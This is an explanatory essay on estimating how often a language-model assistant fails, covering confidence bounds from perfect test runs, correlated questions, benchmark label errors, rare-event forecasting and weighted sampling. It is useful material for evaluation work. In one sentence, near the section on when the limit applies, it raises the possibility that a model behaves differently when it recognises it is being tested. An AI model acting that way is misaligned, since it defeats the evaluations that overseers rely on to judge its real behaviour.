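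Nobody can test a language model exhaustively, because customers can word a question in endless ways and the same prompt can get different answers. But we can still use good answers to estimate an upper limit on how often the model fails. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, call this a less obvious use of testing than finding bugs.

### What twenty good answers rule out

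Suppose the assistant fails on a share p of all requests, and a tester picks n requests at random. The chance that all n answers are right is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An assistant that fails on 13.9% of requests would still give 20 good answers in a row one time in 20, and a worse assistant would do so less often. Twenty good answers therefore rule out failure rates above 13.9% at 95% confidence, but they do not rule out any lower rate.

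| Random requests, all answered correctly | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of missing a hole that covers 1% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost zero |

From about 30 answers upward, 3/n is a good approximation. A single wrong answer among 300 raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

The last column is 0.99^n, the chance that none of the requests falls in the hole. A tester who tries 20 random requests will usually miss a hole of this size, even if the assistant fails on every request in it. The limit applies only to the average over all customers. If 0.5% of requests come from firms with very long leases, the assistant could answer all of those requests wrongly and still have a failure rate below 1%.

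"95% confidence" means that a tester who used this method repeatedly would set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this assistant's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, which would depend on what the tester believed beforehand. The difference is small here, since if every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, 20 good answers would make it 95% probable that the true rate is below 13.3%.

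The error bars that researchers usually report are uninformative for a perfect score, because they are calculated from the standard error √(a(1 − a)/n), which is zero when a, the share of right answers, is 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the method also does poorly on other small tests. In simulated tests of 100 questions, its 95% ranges contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For tests of up to a few hundred questions, the paper recommends either starting from a prior belief, as above, or using the Wilson interval, which most statistics software includes. If the assistant gets three of 300 requests wrong, the usual formula gives a range of −0.1% to 2.1% for the failure rate, while the Wilson interval gives 0.3% to 2.9%.

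### Similar questions count for less

All these figures hold only if the requests are independent. A tester learns less from ten questions about the Ethiopian calendar than from ten unrelated questions, because an assistant that gets the first calendar question right will probably get most of the others right too.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ between results on the same topic. If ρ is 0, the questions are as good as unrelated. If ρ is 1, the assistant always passes or fails a whole topic together, so nine of the ten questions are wasted. With m questions on each topic, n questions are worth about

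n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the tester covers 20 topics with ten questions each, and ρ is 0.5. The 200 questions then count as 200/5.5, or about 36. If all the answers are right, the limit is about 8%, not the 1.5% that 200 independent questions would give.

The 8% is rough, because the formula describes the uncertainty of an average, not the chance of a perfect run. If the failure rates of different topics follow a beta distribution (a common choice for modelling proportions) with the same correlation, the limit is about 5%. A tester can't calculate ρ from a perfect score, since there are no failures to compare, so the value has to come from an earlier version of the assistant or from similar tests.

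*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, with and without allowing for related questions. Allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so its questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. If every passage had the same number of questions, this would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.5 between scores on questions about the same passage. By the same calculation, the correlation was about 0.3 on a maths test that repeats each problem in ten languages, and 0.1 on another reading test. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions in this way.

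Repeated runs of one prompt are also correlated, so twenty prompts with ten runs each provide less evidence than 200 independent tests. If the assistant is very consistent, they may provide little more than 20 would. With a fixed budget, a tester who wants to estimate a failure rate should usually run more prompts and repeat each one fewer times. Finding the edge of a known hole, however, does require repeated runs.

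### When the limit doesn't apply

The calculation also assumes that the tester's questions are a random sample of what users ask, but they seldom are. Testers tend to write short, complete questions, while users leave out the year, paste in a whole email or ask halfway through a conversation about something else. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) acknowledges that even a sample of real requests goes out of date. Data from a trial with early users can bring a test closer to real use, but people may later find new uses for the model.

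Published conversations are weaker evidence because someone chose them. Suppose an assistant fails on one request in five. A conversation of five requests will be perfect 33% of the time, and if ten people each have one, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the conversations is perfect. Someone who sees only that conversation can't apply the formula to its five answers, because the other nine conversations are missing. Failures that people share because they are funny are also selected, so they show that the model can fail but not how often.

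Selection can also affect a careful test. A tester may drop a failed question as unfair, or rerun it until the assistant gets it right, and then report a perfect score. Missed errors have a milder effect. If the person checking the answers overlooks one error in five, the limit for 300 good answers rises from 1.0% to 1.2%.

The limit applies only to the version that the tester tried. GPT-5's next two versions did worse than GPT-5 on the car-wash question, so a version's good record doesn't guarantee that its successor will do as well. Rerunning the old questions will catch some new faults, but if the developers have used those questions to improve the model, a perfect score is no longer much evidence of how it handles other requests. A model might also answer differently when it recognises a test, and the limit would then apply only to its behaviour in tests.

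### Errors that remain in cleaned benchmarks

Faulty questions create the opposite problem, because a right answer can be marked wrong. When models score around 95% on a benchmark, researchers often blame the remaining errors on bad questions and move on to a harder test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) checked whether the questions were to blame.

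The researchers took between 109 and 600 questions from each of 15 older benchmarks, which cover maths, logic, tables, reading, common sense and pictures. Several leading models answered each question, and the researchers read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, such as a maths problem that began with ten cattle stalls and later had twenty.

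The bad questions caused more than half of the models' apparent errors on eight of the 14 text-only benchmarks. The share was 77% on SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems, and 48% on GSM8K. But it was only 10% on Winograd, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and 5% on high-school maths.

After the cleaning, each of the 24 models, all available by January 2025, still made at least one real error. The table gives the number of wrong answers for five of them.

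| Model | GSM8K (274 questions) | High-school maths (268) | Winograd (195) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, November | 7 | 20 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 | 6 | 22 |

In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen, but the correct answer is the coffee.

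The researchers found holes by following up some of the errors. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small named the first event more than 85% of the time, while other models had no trouble with such questions. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a division that had no remainder. In one problem, it correctly worked out that a school trip needed 737 buses, reasoned that nobody can hire part of a bus, and answered 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

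These results are good evidence that a model with a nearly perfect score can still have real failures, but much weaker evidence that any model is reliable, because the sets are small. The o1 model made no errors on a cleaned set of 100 simple equation problems, but its failure rate on such problems could still be as high as 3%. It made two errors on GSM8K, where the rate could be as high as about 2.3%. Vendrow and colleagues make the same point about their smallest sets. They also note that they would have missed a bad question if every model had agreed with its answer key, and that they didn't test programming or tool use.

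### From a small test to millions of requests

With a failure rate of 0.1%, a service that handles a million requests a day would give 1,000 wrong answers daily. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once enough people use a model. To rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 answers without an error.

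Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict such failures from much smaller tests. They find how likely each prompt is to produce a particular bad answer, either by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities that the model computes. This *elicitation probability* can be one in a million, so a tester who ran the prompt once would almost certainly not see the bad answer. The researchers then measure how the highest elicitation probability rises as they add prompts.

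Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000, which means probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. In general, the method assumes that

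−log Q(n) = C / n^k

where Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The researchers estimate C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

The main experiment used requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before post-training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities instead of just the highest ones, gave predictions that were too low 72% of the time.

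Many prompts can add up to a large risk even if none is dangerous by itself. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method only on sets up to 1,000 times larger than the original sample, and the test prompts always came from the same source as the later ones. Ten probabilities are also few for estimating a trend. The method also needs the risk to rise gradually from one prompt to the next, and the experiments don't settle whether it works for holes, where the risk can jump. If the date assistant almost never miscounts in an ordinary year but nearly always miscounts in 2100, a sample without any century years may give no hint of that failure.

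### Turning a search into an estimate

A tester who knows how common each kind of request is can convert the error rate from a search for failures into a failure rate in use. The tester weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how often users make request x and q(x) is how often the search picks it.

In the earlier example, century-year questions make up 2% of requests, and the date assistant fails on 80% of them and on 1% of everything else. Suppose a tester runs 100 probes from each group, so century-year questions make up half the test. Each failure in that group then has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and any other failure 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. If the test finds 80 failures in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is (80 × 0.04 + 1 × 1.96)/200, or 2.6%, which is the true rate.

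In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use this weighting for very rare failures. They wrote about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems. A program learned which names and numbers tended to cause errors and tested more of those. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

The failures were highly concentrated. One problem asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. In 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures, the blue share was 2/7, although the model rarely had trouble with other fractions. Random testing needed up to 156 times as many answers as this method for an equally precise estimate. The method also distinguished models that would look the same on an ordinary benchmark. On one problem, Qwen failed 0.061% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 0.025%.

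Those failure rates are for the most common of 16 answers, so they are little help in estimating how often a user who asks once gets a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to study, which are the cases where a search has the fewest failures to learn from. The most important limitation is that they made every version of a problem equally common. A company has to find out how common each kind of request is, and a mistake there directly affects its estimate of the failure rate.

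Other researchers are working on how to sample rare failures efficiently. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, spend more of their samples on half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure. Their method uses signals from inside the model, so an outsider who sees only the replies can't use it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports good estimates of rates as low as a few in 100,000 from 1,024 checked answers. But in the same evaluation, some estimates that relied on reweighting were far too low because the samples barely covered the failures, and others were far too high because one rare failure turned up by chance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that both kinds of error are harmful, since a low estimate can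 hide a real fault and a high estimate can lead testers to pursue a minor one.

### Random requests and targeted probes together

Software engineers have long argued over whether to hunt for faults (*debug testing*) or imitate normal use (*operational testing*). *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares how reliable each method leaves a program after developers fix the faults it finds, and concludes that the better method depends on the program. Debug testing can waste effort on faults that users almost never meet. Operational testing tends to find the most frequent faults first and also gives an estimate of reliability, but only if the test requests resemble real ones. *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2013) looks for a way to use both.

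The company behind the date assistant can combine them as follows. Suppose it received 50,000 requests last month.

1. It draws 300 of them at random. It draws single requests, not whole conversations, because requests from the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together.
2. It runs each request once in the finished product, with whatever the customer had written before it, and checks every answer against a calendar. Suppose all 300 are right.
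3. It runs its targeted probes and finds the hole at century years. The assistant gets 40 of 50 varied questions wrong.
4. It searches last month's records for requests that fall in the hole and finds 50, or 0.1% of the total.

The random sample had a 74% chance of containing none of those 50 requests, so its perfect score is not surprising. If the assistant fails on real century-year questions as often as it did on the tester's, this hole caused about 40 wrong answers last month, or 0.08% of all requests. The company can check this by running the 50 recorded requests through the assistant. The random sample puts the overall error rate at no more than 1.0%. Together, the two tests suggest that the assistant gave between 40 and 500 wrong answers that month, if customers used the version that was tested.

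| Evidence | What the company can say |
|---|---|
| A salesperson picks out five good conversations | The assistant has answered these questions correctly |
| The assistant passes a set of targeted probes | We looked for these faults and didn't find them |
| It answers 300 random requests correctly | This version fails on at most 1.0% of requests like last month's, with 95% confidence |
| It fails 40 of 50 century-year probes | It has a hole here, but we don't know how often customers meet it |
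| 50 of last month's 50,000 requests fall in the hole | The hole probably caused about 40 wrong answers last month |

Fixing the hole should prevent most of those 40 errors, but it doesn't lower the 1.0% limit. The company needs a larger sample to lower it. Since the fix may have broken something else, the company should draw new requests and run them on the new version.

The property manager can't tell from either monthly figure how often the assistant will fail her. If most of her questions involve counting days across the end of February 2100, her failure rate could be close to 80%. She would find this out much sooner by testing the assistant on a dozen of her own leases than on 300 requests from other customers.
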